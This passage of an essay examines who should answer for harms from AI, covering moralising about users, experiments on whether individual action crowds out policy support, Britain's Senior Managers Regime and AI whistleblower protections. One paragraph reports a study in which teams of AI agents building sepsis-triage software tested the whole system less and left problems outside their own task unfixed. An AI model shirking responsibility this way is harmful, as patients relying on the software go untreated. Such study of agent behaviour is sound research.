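An ordinary user of the model knows nothing about the tests and can't affect the launch. She is responsible for what she does with the model, so the lab's negligence doesn't excuse her if she uses it to break into a hospital's network. But if she only plans a holiday with it, she seems to have done nothing wrong. Her subscription supports the company, but it is one of millions, and cancelling it wouldn't make the next model safer.

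### The moralising of everyday AI use

Many people criticise each other for using AI at all. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) begins with fans who attacked Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video. It argues that this kind of moralising draws attention away from companies and governments, which have far more control over the harm.

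Maitra and colleagues give examples of several kinds of harm. Energy use is often reported per query, and after Sam Altman remarked on the cost of being polite to ChatGPT, some people called on users to stop saying thank you. But companies choose how large to make their models, and they design chatbots to suggest another question after each answer. One study they cite found that AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. OpenAI's response to such errors includes a line telling users to check important information. Companion apps remind lonely teenagers that the character they are talking to isn't real, but the reminder doesn't explain why teenagers can use an app that needs it.

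Maitra and colleagues accept that users keep some responsibility. For example, they think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases that a chatbot had invented. A lawyer has a professional duty to check a citation and can do so in minutes. A teenager who grows dependent on a companion app has no such duty and faces a product designed to hold her attention. So the criticism of moralising becomes weaker the more easily a careful user could have prevented the harm.

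Their more ambitious claim is that blaming users hinders reform. They argue that public debate has limited room, so a story about personal morals often crowds out a political one. They support this with research on climate change, where people have argued for years about whether recycling and flying less distract from government action.

### Does attention to individuals displace reform?

The best-known version of the worry comes from Chater and Loewenstein (2023), two behavioural scientists who had spent much of their careers working on individual behaviour. *The i-frame and the s-frame* distinguishes two ways of looking at a social problem. People using the i-frame focus on individuals and try to help them make better choices within the existing rules, for example by putting graphic warnings on cigarette packets. People using the s-frame focus on the system of rules, norms and institutions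 and try to change it, for example through tobacco taxes and smoking bans.

Nudges, a popular i-frame tool, are small changes in how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. Chater and Loewenstein report that nudges described in academic journals had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points, while 126 trials by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people, averaged only 1.4. Companies that oppose regulation have also promoted the i-frame for decades. The oil company BP, for instance, helped popularise the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

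Since a company's motive doesn't show that the tactic works, Chater and Loewenstein rely partly on six experiments that Loewenstein ran with David Hagmann and Emily Ho. Participants imagined they could introduce a carbon tax. Some could also introduce a nudge that signed households up for renewable energy unless they opted out, and those participants could choose both policies. In the first experiment, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option, but only 55% did when the nudge was also available.

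To check whether people just dislike introducing two policies at once, the researchers offered some participants a nudge about pension saving instead. Support for the tax stayed at about 44%, whereas the green energy nudge reduced it from 45% to 26%. Experts were also affected. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76% of those who considered the tax first supported it, compared with 59% of those who considered the nudge first. The drop wasn't statistically significant in every comparison, but it was clear when the researchers combined the results on climate.

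In the last experiment, 72% of participants who read how little the nudge would achieve supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who considered the nudge without this information. Support for the nudge hardly changed. This suggests that people had supported the tax less because they hoped a painless policy would spare them a costly one, and that telling them how little the nudge would achieve can reduce this effect.

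Other researchers have had mixed results. In a field experiment in Japan, households that reported their own energy saving became less supportive of a carbon tax. But *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports no such effect in two experiments with about 300 people in Iran and 930 in Australia. Participants rated lists of climate measures that were mostly or entirely either personal actions or government policies, and then answered questions about what governments should do. They continued to support government action whichever list they saw.

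The two sets of experiments may not contradict each other. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein offered people a cheap alternative to a specific tax, while Ghasemi and colleagues tested whether thinking about personal action changes general attitudes. A cheap alternative might well weaken support for a particular bill without making anyone care less about reform in general.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also counts against a strong crowding-out effect. *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?* reports a survey of 2,778 Australians in four annual waves from 2021 to 2024. People who took more personal action also took part in more collective action and supported climate policy more strongly in the same year. But increasing their personal efforts didn't by itself make people more or less politically engaged the year after, according to UNSW's *Recycling isn't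 a distraction but it won't stop climate change either* (2026). So the survey also gives little support to the hope that small personal changes turn people into activists.

None of this research is about AI, and one finding suggests that crowding out could be weaker for AI policy. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) found in *Moderating spillover* that thinking about personal behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and did so only when the policy seemed likely to cost individuals money. A carbon tax raises people's fuel bills, but a requirement for AI labs to test their models mainly costs the labs, at least in the short run, so voters have less reason to look for a cheaper substitute. The labs do have that reason, and they can offer legislators a disclaimer or a user education campaign instead of a rule.

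The climate research also concerns consumers and voters, so we can't infer from it whether holding engineers and executives answerable hinders reform. An executive who decides when to release a model is part of the system that s-frame reforms are meant to change. A law that makes her personally answerable for safety gives her a reason to change how the company works.

### Naming the person responsible

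British banking has such a law. After the financial crisis of 2008, a parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, tries to stop this. It works roughly as follows:

1. A bank needs the regulators' approval before it gives someone a senior management role.
2. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these fit together, so that somebody is answerable for every important area.
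3. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban that manager. They have to show that the manager didn't take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

The original law would have made managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped this requirement in 2016. The regime is still much stricter than anything described so far for AI companies, where an inquiry may have to begin by finding out whose job it was to prevent the harm.

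A failure at the bank TSB shows how the regime can work when technology and suppliers are involved. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them properly. Regulators held Abarca and the bank each responsible for their own failings, even though the supplier had also made mistakes.

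Abarca's case is quite different from a moral crumple zone, because he had the authority to ask harder questions. A company could still abuse a regime like this by giving the title to someone junior while someone else makes the decisions. Requiring a regulator's approval makes that harder, provided the regulator checks what the person has the power to decide.

It is harder to say whether the regime has made banks behave better. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, evaluated the regime in 2020, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed said individual behaviour had improved as a result. But firms may be reluctant to criticise a regulator's rules to the regulator itself, and the survey couldn't compare them with similar firms outside the regime. The regulators have punished few senior managers, which could mean that the threat of punishment works or that cases are hard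 to prove.

Banks also complain about the paperwork. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime, aiming to halve the burden on firms. Fewer roles would need advance approval, and the annual checks on less senior staff would become more flexible. The government wanted to keep the principle that named managers answer for their areas. AI labs could probably begin by naming people for a short list of duties, such as approving releases, stopping tests and reporting incidents.

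*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) offers a parallel from an experiment with AI agents. Single agents and teams of nine built software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to trade missed cases against cost. With one model, Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by single agents. Agents in teams tested the whole system less often and were less likely to fix problems outside their own task, and these differences statistically accounted for most of the gap. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help. Naming one safety lead with authority to change anyone's work often helped, and did so more reliably when combined with a written safety specification.

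This result is useful for designing teams of agents, but for human organisations it offers at most a hypothesis that naming a manager makes people behave better. The agents had no careers to protect, no manager to fear and no reason to hide mistakes from a regulator, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models, and in a second task, recommending news, the shirking of responsibility explained the gap less well.

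### Protecting people who speak up

A named manager can answer only for problems that come to light, and the person who knows about a problem is often more junior. Griffin says that whistleblowing can mean giving up a whole career. AI companies have sometimes added to the risk. OpenAI's exit agreements could cost departing employees their vested shares if they criticised the company. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and released former employees from them.

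The following month, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. Their main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, but many of AI's dangers aren't yet illegal.

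California's SB 53 partly addresses this. A developer of the largest models can't punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest companies must also have an anonymous reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

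But the protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a danger may have to rely on weaker laws. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which excludes a biased lending model. The employee must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with the right role inside the company. SB 53 would probably not have protected an OpenAI employee who warned Australia about the Medicare breach before the company did.

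A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and protect reports of serious dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who lost a job for making a report could claim reinstatement and double back pay, and companies couldn't use employment contracts to remove these rights.

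Even a good law mostly helps after retaliation has happened, and a court can't make colleagues trust someone again. Senior people may also try to find out who complained. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. He was one of the first people they punished after the Senior Managers Regime began, and he kept his job until 2021.

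Structural reformers have particular reason to want this protection, because outsiders often can't see the causes they care about. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave American legislators internal research on the harm done by the company's recommendation algorithms. She said she had left after the company dissolved her team, which dealt with the effects on elections and public life. Her documents concerned what the company's leaders knew and what they chose to prioritize. Outsiders could hardly have learned this if she had decided that the system was to blame and there was nothing she could do.
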